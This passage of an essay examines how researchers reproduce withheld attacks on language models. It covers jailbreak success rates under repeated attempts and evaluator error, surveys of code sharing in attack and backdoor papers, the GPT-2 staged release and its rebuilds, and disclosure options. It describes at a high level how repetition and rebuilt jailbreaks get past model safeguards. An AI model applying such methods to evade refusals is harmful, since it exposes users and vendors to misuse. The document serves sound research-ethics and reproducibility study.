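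The evaluator's mistakes accumulate in the same way. If an evaluator wrongly passes 1% of failed answers, and its mistakes are independent, an attack that never works will appear to succeed on about 60% of requests after 90 attempts at each. An evaluator that looks reliable when tested on single answers can therefore be much less reliable when it has to pick the best of many.

Nguyen and colleagues found that changing the number of attempts can reverse the ranking of two attacks. In their main test on Vicuna, DeepInception had one answer per request and scored 32% under the Qwen3 evaluator, while rewriting had up to 25 and scored 64%. When they limited both attacks to five answers, DeepInception rose to 66% and rewriting fell to 16%. The change also cut rewriting from five parallel searches to one, so the number of answers may not be the only cause of its lower score. For DeepInception, the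 formula gives 85% after five independent attempts, again more than the measured 66%.

They also sent each of the 50 requests to Llama 2 unaltered, 100 times, at temperature 0.8. With one attempt per request, the success rate had been 0% by all three evaluators. After 100 attempts, it was 100% by keyword, 80% by the classifier and 50% by the Qwen3 evaluator. One of the researchers read the responses informally and put the rate at about 42%. An attack that makes 100 attempts should therefore be compared with sending the same unaltered request 100 times, because repetition alone can produce successes.

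### What a rebuilder needs to know about attempts and selection

An attack may generate more answers than the evaluator considers. In the study by Nguyen and colleagues, rewriting could produce up to 25 answers per request, but the final selection considered only the last answer from each of five searches. PAIR could produce nine answers, and the final selection considered three. If a paper mentions only "25 queries", someone reproducing the attack can't tell whether a successful answer counts when it isn't the last one in its search.

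When an attack produces several answers, the result also depends on how the scored answer is selected. Keyword matching counted the attack as a success if any answer passed, and the Qwen3 evaluator took the highest score. The classifier judged only one answer, picked by a separate scoring program, so a poor pick could turn a success into a failure. Anyone reproducing the attack needs to know who or what chose the answer, whether the attack stopped at the first success, and whether the evaluator that guided the search also gave the final score. If it did, the search may have exploited that evaluator's mistakes.

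*LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) also lists message formatting and the target model's numerical precision among the settings that vary between studies and often go unreported. It argues that researchers spend considerable effort recovering the exact set-up of earlier work.

If the authors do not answer questions about how many attempts they allowed, the rebuilder can save every model response in order and calculate the success rate after one attempt, two attempts and so on. If the rebuilt attack reaches the published rate at 18 attempts, the rebuilder can claim that it matches the paper only on the condition that the authors allowed about 18. Several evaluators can score the same saved responses with little extra work. The reproduction gap should be calculated with the original evaluator's score. A common evaluator and a common limit on attempts are better for comparing different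 attacks, which is why Fang and colleagues also run their rebuilt jailbreaks through one fixed test system.

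## Surveys of how often code is shared and whether authors answer requests

Someone reproducing an attack who can't find a setting in the paper can look for the code or write to the authors. Surveys suggest that about a third of papers on the security of language systems have no usable public code, although very few of those papers mention misuse. When researchers in the wider field asked authors for missing code, they received it a little more than a quarter of the time.

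### Text-attack papers without code

Lent and colleagues examined 80 peer-reviewed papers on attacking and defending language systems. They searched the ACL Anthology, an archive of computational-linguistics papers, for "security" together with terms for kinds of attack, such as "adversarial" and "backdoor". They left out "attack" and "defense" to avoid influencing the results. Sixty of the papers date from 2019 to 2023 and twenty from 2024.

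The papers cover three kinds of attack. Adversarial attacks alter the text a model receives, as the misspelling attack does. Backdoor attacks plant a hidden trigger during training, so that the model misbehaves whenever the trigger appears. Data-reconstruction attacks recover private text from a model.

For each paper, Lent and colleagues recorded whether it mainly proposed an attack or a defence, whether it discussed ethics or misuse, and whether it had working links to actual scripts. They found no usable public code for 29 of the 80 papers (36%) and no discussion of ethics in 41 (51%). No paper reported coordinated disclosure (telling the affected vendor before publication), though some authors may have warned a vendor without saying so. Many target models were small ones that the researchers had trained themselves, or older public models such as BERT, so it was often unclear whom to tell.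 But papers on newer commercial models did not mention disclosure either.

Lent and colleagues also published their annotations paper by paper, which makes it possible to compare attacks with defences.

| Main contribution | Papers | Usable code | Empty repository or broken link | No code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 44 | 32 (73%) | 1 | 11 |
| Defence | 30 | 15 (50%) | 4 | 11 |
| Both | 6 | 4 (67%) | 0 | 2 |
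| All | 80 | 51 (64%) | 5 | 24 |

Attack papers shared code more often than defence papers. If fear of misuse were the main reason for missing code, one would expect defence papers to share more often. The difference of 23 percentage points is only moderately strong evidence, since an exact test gives a 5% probability of a split at least this uneven by chance. The difference also shrinks to 12 points if empty repositories and broken links count as attempts to share. It is widest among papers on adversarial attacks, where 18 of 22 attack papers but only three of nine defence papers had usable code.

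### How much of the missing code is deliberate

The 36% includes three empty repositories and two broken links, which may be the result of neglect. The other 24 papers have no code at all, and the survey did not record why. The figure therefore does not measure the share of papers whose authors withheld code for ethical reasons.

Only three of the 24 papers without code mention misuse anywhere, so at most three of the 80 (4%) can have given it as the reason their code is missing. Other authors may have had the same worry without stating it, so the share that withheld code for this reason is unknown. Fear of misuse is an unlikely explanation for a few papers. Two of the 29 without usable code claim that their work carries no inherent risk, and a third describes its defence as impossible to misuse.

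Authors who discussed misuse usually released their code anyway. Of the 30 papers that mention it, 23 (77%) had usable code, compared with 28 of the other 50 (56%). Among attack papers alone, the figures are 17 of 19 and 15 of 25. The discussion of misuse may not have caused the release, since authors who think carefully about ethics may also take more care over their code.

The survey may miss some deliberate withholding. It counted any repository that contained scripts as usable, even if the authors had withheld the trained weights or the prompts. Lent and colleagues also excluded preprints, although they note that many attack papers appear only as preprints. Preprint authors may share more or less than authors in the sample.

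Researchers often give no reason for withholding data. In *Get in Researchers; We're Measuring Reproducibility*, Olszewski, Lu and colleagues (2023) reviewed 744 papers that used machine learning, from four leading security conferences between 2013 and 2022. The data were unavailable for 269 papers, 243 of which gave no reason. The rest described the data as sensitive or proprietary. Olszewski and colleagues did not record reasons for missing code.

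### What happens when researchers ask

Wieling, Rawee and van Noord (2018), in *Reproducibility in Computational Linguistics*, surveyed all 395 full papers from the 2011 and 2016 annual meetings of the Association for Computational Linguistics. If a paper used code but gave no working link to it, they e-mailed the authors. They sent the first e-mail in September 2017 and a reminder in October, but authors whose links had broken got only one e-mail.

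| Result of the request for code | 2011 papers | 2016 papers | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 118 | 141 | 259 |
| Authors supplied code or a new link | 21 (18%) | 51 (36%) | 72 (28%) |
| Authors said sharing was impossible | 46 (39%) | 42 (30%) | 88 (34%) |
| No reply | 43 (36%) | 32 (23%) | 75 (29%) |
| Authors promised code but never sent it | 5 (4%) | 12 (9%) | 17 (7%) |
| Broken link never replaced | 3 (3%) | 4 (3%) | 7 (3%) |

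At least 177 of the 259 requests, or 68%, received an answer, but fewer than half of the answers provided any code. Requests about the newer papers were twice as likely to produce it. The 2011 papers were more than six years old by the time of the request, and some authors had changed jobs or lost their files. Others could not share their code because it relied on a company's proprietary tools. Wieling and colleagues do not mention fear of misuse among their example reasons, but most papers at a general language-processing conference do not describe attacks.

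The Chicago group's reply to Juuti and colleagues in 2018, that it was unable to share its fake-review model, was a common kind of answer. Juuti and colleagues did get answers to some technical questions by e-mail, which is a smaller request than asking for a working program. Wieling and colleagues did not test how often authors answer such questions.

Someone rebuilding an attack would probably get less code than Wieling and colleagues did. Their e-mails named a former president of the association as one of the senders, and recipients thought someone would try to reproduce their particular study, so Wieling and colleagues consider their success rate an upper bound. Access can also be slow. About 1% of the papers Olszewski and colleagues reviewed offered code only on request, and some requests for it had been pending for months.

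Having the code did not guarantee a reproduction. Wieling and colleagues tried to reproduce ten papers for which they had both code and data, spending up to eight working hours on each. They chose nine at random and included the tenth because its authors had asked. They contacted the authors if the code would not run or gave different results. They reproduced one paper exactly and five others approximately, mostly to within two percentage points. If code obtained by request reproduces results equally often, about one request in six would lead to a reproduced result, though ten papers are too few for a reliable estimate.

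One of the successful reproductions also depended on an old version of a software toolkit. The paper reported 94.98% accuracy, and Wieling and colleagues measured 94.8% with the original toolkit version but only 83.3% with the latest one. Anyone who asks authors for code should therefore ask for version numbers too.

Experiments with human readers can be harder to repeat, because another team also needs the instructions, the questionnaire and details of the participants. Belz and others titled a 2023 paper "Missing information, unresponsive authors, experimental flaws", and its subtitle calls it impossible to assess how reproducible earlier human evaluations are. *With a Little Help from the Authors* (2023) reproduced a human evaluation of software that detects translation errors, and its title credits the original researchers' help. A team rebuilding the fake-review generator would need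 similar help to repeat the 2017 reader study.

### When the paper has to be enough

If a request for code fails, reproduction depends on the paper's description. In *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, Raff (2019) studied 255 papers from 1984 to 2017 that he had tried to implement, to find which features of a paper are associated with successful reproduction. He did not look at the authors' code, even when it was public, because it might have revealed details missing from the paper. His study is therefore a better guide to reimplementing withheld attacks than surveys of released code.

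According to *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)*, which summarises an article about Raff's work, clear writing and code snippets or pseudocode made papers easier to reproduce. Pseudocode that kept referring to other sections was harder to use. Papers that emphasised experiments were easier to reproduce than more theoretical ones. Raff also found it helpful when authors posted revised versions of their papers and answered questions by e-mail.

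Some of these associations may have a common cause. Authors who answer e-mails may also write clearer papers, so an answer could predict successful reproduction without contributing much to it. The 2017 fake-review paper has two of the favourable features, pseudocode and authors who answered questions, but it still left some settings unspecified.

Many papers omit basic settings. Olszewski and colleagues checked whether each of the 744 papers they reviewed described its training procedure and its hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training, such as the number of layers.

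| Description in the paper | Hyperparameters | Training procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 312 (42%) | 410 (55%) |
| Partial | 165 (22%) | 166 (22%) |
| None | 267 (36%) | 168 (23%) |

About 60% of the same papers had no public code. Olszewski and colleagues do not report how many lacked both code and any description of hyperparameters. If the two omissions were independent, about a fifth of the papers would lack both, and the share would be higher if authors who leave out one tend to leave out the other. Reimplementing a paper that lacks both requires a good deal of guesswork.

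Small omissions from a paper can make a reproduction measurably less accurate. Wieling and colleagues recount that when Bikel tried in 2004 to rebuild a well-known program for analysing sentence structure using only the published details, the error rate was 11% higher than the original's. Even the original researcher may not remember every detail. In 2013, Fokkens and others reported two failed reproductions, although one member of their team had written the paper they were trying to reproduce.

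### Why the surveys disagree

| Survey | Papers | Years | Public code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wieling and colleagues | 145 on language processing | 2011 | 19% |
| Wieling and colleagues | 221 on language processing | 2016 | 36% |
| Olszewski and colleagues | 744 on machine learning, from security conferences | 2013–2022 | 40% |
| Lent and colleagues | 80 on attacks and defences for language systems | 2019–2024 | 64% |

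The papers' dates probably explain part of the difference. Those examined by Lent and colleagues are newer, and Wieling and colleagues found that the share of papers with a working link to code almost doubled in five years. The subject may matter too, because the security conferences publish work on malware, passwords and web privacy as well as attacks on models, and some of the data and code in those areas may be harder to release. Search effort does not explain the gap. Olszewski and colleagues found less code even though they also searched the web and the authors' own sites when it was missing from the paper.

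The upward trend did not continue in 2024. In the sample of Lent and colleagues, ten of the 20 papers from that year had usable code (50%), compared with 41 of the 60 earlier ones (68%). This decline could easily be due to chance. The only comparable figure for jailbreaks from 2026 comes from Fang and colleagues, who found no usable code for eight of the 30 attacks they chose to rebuild (27%). They did not choose these attacks to represent the field, so the figure is a rough guide at best.

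*What Limits Us?* (2026), a much larger survey, analysed the limitations that language-processing researchers report in their own papers. Only 181 papers, or 1.13%, mention a reproducibility gap, a category that includes incomplete code, missing settings and baselines that the researchers could not reproduce. This figure measures something different from the 36%, but the contrast suggests that authors seldom regard missing code as a limitation of their own work, or at least seldom say so. Someone rebuilding a method therefore cannot rely on the paper to list what is missing.

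The surveys differ even more in how often results could be reproduced. Olszewski and colleagues tried to run the code of 298 papers, but more than half of the programs did not run. They obtained results within 5% of the published ones for 59 papers, or 20% of those with code and 8% of all 744. Wieling and colleagues approximately reproduced six of ten papers with code. Raff, without using any of the papers' code, reproduced 64% of those he attempted.

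These studies used different methods, so their results do not show that having the code makes reproduction harder. Olszewski and colleagues spent at most an hour getting each program to work and limited training to ten hours, so some of their failures were probably programs that needed more time. Wieling and colleagues allowed eight hours of work and asked the authors for help. Raff wrote his own programs, so dead links and outdated software in someone else's repository did not hold him up. He had also set out to implement the papers in his sample, which may have been easier to reproduce than a random selection. Gundersen and colleagues, by comparison, succeeded with only a third of the papers that came without code.

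Formal checks may improve the quality of released code. Olszewski and colleagues studied four conferences, including USENIX Security, which since 2020 has had a committee that tests code if authors submit it. They found that code submitted to the committee worked more often than other code, though the sample was too small for a statistical test. Across all four conferences, the number of papers that shared code did not change significantly after 2020 (p = 0.068). This is only weak evidence that such committees have no effect on sharing, because the other three conferences had no committee then.

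## The ethics of withholding an attack and of rebuilding it

Researchers who withhold attack code hope to make misuse harder, but they also make their results harder to check. A second team that rebuilds the attack and publishes its version may make both checking and misuse easier again. Which choice does less harm depends mainly on whether likely misusers could build the attack themselves and whether defenders can use the extra time to prepare.

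### The case for withholding

Anyone working from a published description still has to write the program, guess the missing settings and often pay for training. A determined attacker will do this, but many would-be misusers can only run someone else's program. Withholding the code can also deter skilled people if the attack earns them little. A seller of fake reviews can already pay people to write them, so a generator is attractive only if it is cheap to set up. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* (2019) accordingly disputes the near-universal belief that access to AI is good in itself.

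Secrecy may also give defenders time to train a detector or change a vulnerable system. According to a 2022 report by the security company Rapid7, cited by Lent and colleagues, attackers exploited more than half of the widely exploited software vulnerabilities within a day of disclosure. Working code would let them act even faster. Text that deceives people is harder to defend against than a software fault, because a patch can't make readers less susceptible to it. In *Why we release our security research*, Elastic, a company that normally publishes its findings, describes attacks with generated text and images as attacks on human perception.

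The strongest moral argument is that researchers get most of the credit for publishing an attack, while much of the risk falls on people who had no say in the decision. These include restaurants that lose customers to fake reviews and people whose private messages an attack recovers from a language model. Lent and colleagues add speakers of languages with little training data, since models are often less secure in those languages and attackers have begun to exploit this.

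### The case against

Security through obscurity means relying on attackers not knowing how something works. Lent and colleagues report that computer-security researchers have largely rejected it because secrets are hard to keep, secrecy makes people feel safer than they are, and science needs openness. Supporters of withholding can answer that they want a delay, and that six months of secrecy may be enough. This is a fair reply if the authors say what should happen during the delay and when they will reconsider, but few do so.

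Lent and colleagues also argue that criminals will always find time to rebuild an attack, whereas defenders are busy with other duties and need ready-made code. This is convincing for lucrative attacks. It is less convincing for opportunists, who would use a free program but never write one. The two sides are partly talking about different attackers, so researchers who withhold code should state which kind they are worried about.

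Another objection to withholding an attack is that nobody else can check how dangerous it is. When OpenAI withheld its GPT-2 language model in 2019, many academics suspected a publicity stunt. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, describes their reaction as largely negative, with some claiming that the model was nothing special. Authors can answer such doubts by giving selected outsiders access, but this favors people they know and trust. A student at a little-known university may have as good a reason to study the attack as a well-connected professor, but much less chance of getting access.

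Some critics expect the public to adapt. The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019) compares generated text to Photoshop, which deceived people until they learned to distrust pictures. The comparison leaves out the people deceived in the meantime. Distrust also does harm, because a reader who stops believing online reviews ignores the honest ones too.

### When publication helps attackers more than defenders

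In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) ask what determines whether a publication helps attackers or defenders more. Factors include whether attackers would have acquired the knowledge anyway and how well each side can absorb and apply it. For defenders, it also matters how much effort they can put into finding a solution, whether an effective one exists, and how hard it is to get everyone to adopt it.

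Whether these factors favour publication depends on the text attack. Attackers learn little from a paper on misspellings, because anyone can think of swapping two letters in a word. Defenders learn how much accuracy they lose and can recover a good part of it by adding a word-recognition model, so publication probably favours defence. A large text generator, however, takes money and expertise to train, and there is no dependable remedy for readers who believe what it writes. Publishing the trained weights may therefore favour attackers, even if publishing the paper does not.

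Shevlane and Dafoe conclude that AI researchers cannot simply adopt the habits of software security, where disclosure often favours defence because vendors can issue a patch. Lent and colleagues accept that models are harder to repair than software. They give the example of LAION-5B, an image collection that was taken offline after researchers found child sexual abuse material in it. Companies that had already trained models on it had to choose between expensive retraining and accepting the risk. Lent and colleagues still favour disclosure, because people who know about a risk can decide how to handle it, for instance by switching models. They would publish by default and explain any exception, whereas Shevlane and Dafoe want the benefits and harms of disclosure weighed for each kind of research. Shevlane and Dafoe's approach seems better for deciding whether to release weights or code, though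 its factors are not quantified and careful people can disagree about how they apply to the same attack.

### GPT-2 in 2019

The best-documented test of these arguments is GPT-2, a general-purpose text generator that was only a potential text attack. When OpenAI announced it in February 2019, the largest version had about 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training, and had learned to predict the next word by training on 40 gigabytes of web text. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists misleading news articles, impersonation, fake social-media posts and spam among the possible misuses. The company withheld the large model's weights, the training code and the training data, but published a paper, a model less than a tenth of the size, and the code for generating text with that smaller model.

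OpenAI knew that others could reproduce the work. It said it wanted to limit how many organisations could do so at first and to give researchers time to discuss the consequences. It called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. In May it adopted what it called a staged release, publishing larger versions one at a time and studying the effects of each. A team at Cornell University asked people how credible they found texts from three of the four versions.

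| Released in 2019 | Parameters | Credibility out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | not reported |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1,558 million | 6.91 |

OpenAI took the small difference between the last two versions as a reason to release the largest. This is sensible for a single step but risky as a general rule, because small differences can add up to a large one. The largest version scored 0.84 points higher than the one released in May.

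The delay produced some useful research, but no adequate defence. OpenAI trained a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's texts, but it had estimated that a deployed system would need 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy. This difference matters a lot when generated texts are rare. If the model wrote 100 of the 10,000 texts on a website, a detector that classified 95% of both generated and human texts correctly would flag 95 generated texts and 495 human ones, so five flags in six would be wrong. At 99.9% accuracy, only about one flag in eleven would be wrong.

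In November OpenAI reported no strong evidence that GPT-2 had been misused, although it had seen people discuss using it for spam and phishing. This fits equally well with the view that withholding worked and the view that the danger was small. OpenAI also acknowledged that it could not know about every threat and that motivated people could build such a model themselves.

By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and none of them had published a full-size model. By then the protection depended more on those groups' restraint than on the difficulty of replicating the model. That restraint can easily fail, even if each group is likely to hold back. If each of five groups has an independent 80% chance of not publishing, the chance that all five hold back is \(0.8^5\), or about 33%. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this the unilateralist's curse. When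 any one of several groups can act alone, the most optimistic group decides for everyone, even if the others are right to be cautious.

### Two rebuilds and two decisions

In June 2019 Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, announced that he had rebuilt the largest GPT-2. According to his *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, the work took about 200 hours and cost him €600 to €800. Google gave him free computing power for training through a programme for researchers. Leahy collected his own web pages and had to guess several settings, including dropout and the learning-rate schedule. He also used a training algorithm that needs less memory than OpenAI's. He promised to publish the weights on 1 July unless someone convinced him not to.

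Six days after explaining his plan, Leahy changed his mind. A discussion post with the same title as his second essay, *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, quotes his reasons at length. He had learned a good deal from an hour's conversation with three OpenAI employees, but it was Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on AI safety, who persuaded him. Shlegeris's argument hardly depended on GPT-2. He argued that someone will eventually build a truly dangerous system, and that by then researchers need to be in the habit of respecting one another's safety concerns. If researchers are rewarded for publishing quickly and ridiculed for delaying, everyone will cut corners. Leahy still stood by most of his earlier case for release.

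The argument's weak point is that Leahy wanted researchers to respect such concerns even when they turn out to be wrong, which would let any first author block publication without evidence. A company could use that power to hold back competitors. One participant in the discussion asked whether only well-funded organisations should have the most advanced models. Asking researchers to wait and listen is easier to defend than asking them to obey, and Leahy's month-long notice would have given them time to listen without requiring them to obey.

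His copy also turned out to be much worse than the original. In an addendum dated 13 June, he published perplexities that OpenAI had helped him measure.

| Test text | GPT-2 | Leahy's copy |
|---|---|---|
| WikiText-2 | 18.67 | 43.79 |
| LAMBADA | 8.63 | 109.47 |
| Penn Treebank | 36.51 | 202.29 |

Leahy had assumed that his model was as good as OpenAI's because he had used at least as much hardware and followed the paper as closely as he could. His own tests had mixed training text with test text. He now thought the copy was less dangerous than the smallest GPT-2, which anyone could download. He still withheld it, partly because somebody might use it to build a better model and partly because releasing it would have undermined his message. Critics called the decision symbolic. It was also incomplete, since he had already published his code and a smaller version of his model, which was still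 slightly larger than OpenAI's May version. People had debated the model's release for days, although a sound evaluation before the announcement would have shown that it posed almost no new risk.

Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, made the opposite decision later that year. *OpenGPT-2* describes how they and their colleagues adapted the code of Grover, a news-writing model, and kept nearly all its settings. For training data they followed links from Reddit posts with more than three upvotes, as OpenAI had done. They removed Wikipedia pages, which several tests use, along with near-duplicates, texts in other languages and very short documents. OpenAI had never published its filtering rules, so they could not tell whether theirs matched. They later noticed from samples OpenAI had released that its documents had a maximum length, while theirs did not.

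Gokaslan and colleagues judged the copy equivalent to GPT-2 because the two had similar perplexities on most test sets. This is much better evidence than Leahy had at first, but perplexity measures only how well a model predicts text. OpenAI worried that readers would believe the text the model generated, and Gokaslan and colleagues report no test with readers. They tried several times to ask the GPT-2 researchers about the model and its evaluation, without success.

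Gokaslan and colleagues gave two reasons for publishing the weights. They argued that if two students with no experience in language modelling could rebuild GPT-2, many others could too, so withholding it achieved little. They also cited the Grover team's finding that large text generators are the best tools for detecting generated text, so defenders needed them. The first reason holds only for people with the resources to rebuild the model. Gokaslan and colleagues estimated the computing cost at about $50,000, which Google had covered for them. Once the weights were public, a spammer without such a sponsor could download the model instead of needing $50,000 and some skill to rebuild it.

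Even so, the release probably did little harm. OpenAI had already published the 774-million-parameter version, which readers found nearly as credible as the full one, and it released the original within about three months. In the meantime, detection researchers had a full-sized model they could use without an agreement with OpenAI. If the students had published their copy in March, when only the smallest version was available, the case for release would have been much weaker.

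### What a rebuilder owes

The first authors' decision does not bind other researchers. They allowed others to reimplement the method when they published it, and they have no special right to decide what happens to code they did not write. Their reasons still count as evidence, because they know the attack best and may have seen results they left out of the paper. Leahy, for example, learned from his conversation that OpenAI had discussed the release far more thoroughly than its announcement suggested. Anyone who publishes a copy makes a new decision about release and is responsible for the consequences, whatever the first authors did.

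Rebuilders should therefore consult the original authors before publishing, though people disagree about how. One participant in the discussion of Leahy's essay thought Leahy should have written to OpenAI privately before setting a public deadline. Another view is that Leahy heard the arguments that changed his mind only because he announced his plan publicly, and Shlegeris confirmed that he would not otherwise have contacted him. OpenAI contacted Leahy almost immediately after he threatened to publish, while Gokaslan and colleagues, who had technical questions, never reached the researchers they wrote to. Two cases are weak evidence, but a private message followed by a public announcement with a date would combine both approaches. Lent and colleagues recommend giving vendors 60 to 90 days' notice of a vulnerability, and the same period seems reasonable for the original authors.

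Whether a published copy undoes the protection of withholding the original code depends on what the copy adds to the tools already available. A copy of the 2017 fake-review generator would add very little today except as a baseline, because better models are public. The same is true of most misspelling and synonym attacks on classifiers that researchers trained for their own experiments. But a public copy of a jailbreak that still works on a hosted commercial model would let anyone with an account use it immediately.

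A rebuilder is well placed to tell these cases apart. The vendor may have fixed the weakness since the original paper was published, but the rebuilder has just run the attack and knows whether it still succeeds. A high success rate on a current model is evidence of an open weakness and a reason to tell the vendor, even if the original authors already did. Until the vendor has had time to respond, the rebuilder can publish the reproduction gap and keep the program private. The 2018 rebuilders went a little further and offered to share code with bona fide researchers.

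Running the experiment can also cause harm, so nobody should test a rebuilt review generator by posting its output on a real review site. Lent and colleagues praise a study of private data recovery in which the researchers planted invented personal details in the training text and then tried to recover them. They recommend considering such safeguards while planning the work, and weighing the harm of running a study against the harm of not running it. They also warn that general checklists help little here. One checklist includes the question of whether anyone could use the work to manipulate people, and for a text attack the answer is nearly always yes.

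### Options between full release and secrecy

| Option | What others can verify | What a misuser gains |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs without the generator | quality of the text and performance of detectors, at the published settings only | sample texts, but no means of adapting them |
| A detector | how well it recognises known outputs | a way to check whether a text will be flagged |
| Gated access | everything, but only for approved researchers | nothing, unless somebody leaks it or approves the wrong person |
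| Code on request | as much as the authors choose to send | little, if the authors check who is asking |
| Coordinated disclosure | the vendor can confirm the weakness before publication, and others can study it afterwards | nothing before publication, and possibly an outdated attack afterwards |

Publishing outputs is the most underused of these options. OpenAI released 250,000 training samples generated by each of GPT-2's four sizes at temperature 1, and another 250,000 from each with every word chosen from the 40 most likely. It also released product reviews that the full model wrote after extra training on Amazon reviews, a task close to that of the 2017 generator. These releases let anyone work on detection without being able to generate new text.

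The samples also show why samples from a single setting are not enough. OpenAI's first detectors were right about 95% of the time on text generated with the 40-word limit, but only about 75% to 90% of the time without it. A researcher with only the first kind of sample would have thought detection much easier than it is. Samples from a general model like GPT-2 help misusers very little, because real web pages are free and are better training material, but a jailbreak's outputs may themselves be the dangerous part.

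Publishing a detector helps attackers as well as defenders. OpenAI published its own while acknowledging that adversaries could use it to evade detection more easily. If a detector catches 95% of generated texts, someone with a copy needs about twenty attempts to find a text that passes. A website can avoid this by keeping its detector private, but then outside researchers cannot measure how well it works.

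Gated access allows the fullest verification. OpenAI shared the unreleased GPT-2 versions with partners, and by August four research organisations were studying credibility, misuse by extremists, bias and detection. The group at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extra training could make GPT-2 produce propaganda for four extremist ideologies. Outsiders could not have tested this on the full model. OpenAI also published a template of the legal agreement for other organisations to use. The weakness of gated access is that the selection of partners can depend on connections. An open application procedure with stated criteria would reduce this problem.

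Offering help on request is less work for researchers but gives readers less assurance. *Vulnerable Code Search* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on systems that search for computer code. The researchers withhold their program "to mitigate the risk of potential misuse" and invite interested researchers to contact the first author to discuss implementation details. They do not promise to share the code or say how they will decide whom to help. In the wider field, such requests produced code only a little more than a quarter of the time. Still, the researchers give a reason and a contact, which is more than most papers without code provide.

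Coordinated disclosure suits attacks on systems that a vendor maintains. Lent and colleagues cite Carlini and others, who extracted part of a commercial language model, reported the attack to OpenAI, and published only after the company had responded. Disclosure is harder for a public model that nobody maintains. Lent and colleagues suggest writing to the model's creators or posting a notice on the site that hosts it. If the weakness is serious and there is nobody to fix it, researchers can tell an emergency response team, which handles security incidents, instead of the public. Contacting vendors personally also takes time, and researchers often test an attack on many models at once.

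Disclosure also makes later reproduction harder if it leads the vendor to fix the weakness, because even a faithful copy of the attack will then fail. Authors who expect a fix should save the target model's responses with the dates of their tests, and give approved researchers access to these records.

### What conferences require

As of 2025, three important venues have different rules on sharing code. USENIX Security, a leading computer-security conference, requires authors to make their code and data available or justify in the paper why they cannot, and to discuss the ethics of their work. NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference, encourages authors to release code, but reviewers may not reject a paper for lacking it unless the code is central to the contribution, as with a new benchmark. In its checklist, NeurIPS also asks authors who release models with a high risk of misuse to describe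 their safeguards, such as usage rules or restricted access. The checklist used in the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) review system covers potential risks and experimental settings but does not make releasing code a condition of acceptance.

The NeurIPS and ACL rules let authors withhold an attack with little explanation. The USENIX rule is closest to the recommendation of Lent and colleagues, who want researchers to release code that demonstrates an attack when this is appropriate, and otherwise to explain in the paper why it is not. They also ask whether the description is safe to publish if the code is too dangerous, a question few authors seem to consider. A paper that prints the full algorithm and withholds only the program assumes that having to write the program themselves will stop misusers.

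### What withholding still protects

That assumption has become much weaker. AI agents running on ordinary commercial models rebuilt published jailbreaks in about half an hour on average. Someone who wants to misuse an attack no longer needs to be a good programmer to build it from a clear description. Defenders benefit as much from these agents, so withheld code also delays them less than it used to. Withholding code still hinders verification, because a copy that an agent wrote from the paper is not the program that produced the published result. For attacks that need only a short program, withholding the code now seems to give little protection in return for that harm to verification.

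Trained weights are harder to rebuild because they take computing time as well as code, though this protection weakens as computing gets cheaper. *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20* (Willison, 2024) reports the price of retraining the smallest GPT-2 five years after its release. The version that OpenAI withheld is more than twelve times as large and would have cost considerably more to retrain. Even so, authors who withhold weights should expect to reconsider the decision within a few years.

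Withholding data can protect for longer if nobody else can collect it. Leahy and the Brown students could rebuild GPT-2 because its training text came from public web pages. An attack trained on private messages, or on a review site's confidential fraud records, could not be reproduced in the same way. Authors often have legal reasons to withhold such data anyway.

Withholding the prompts gives intermediate protection. If an attack's success depends mostly on exact wording, an agent with only a general description has to search for wording that works. It may find some, especially if the paper explains why the original prompts worked and attempts on the target model are unlimited. Withholding the explanation too would give more protection, but other researchers could learn almost nothing from the paper.

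The case for withholding is clearest for outputs that are harmful in themselves, such as usable instructions for causing injury, because someone who has them can misuse them without the attack. But evaluators disagree so much about whether a jailbreak succeeded that a success rate is hard to interpret without the outputs. Authors can publish the scores and let a few approved readers outside the team check the full outputs against the paper's claims.
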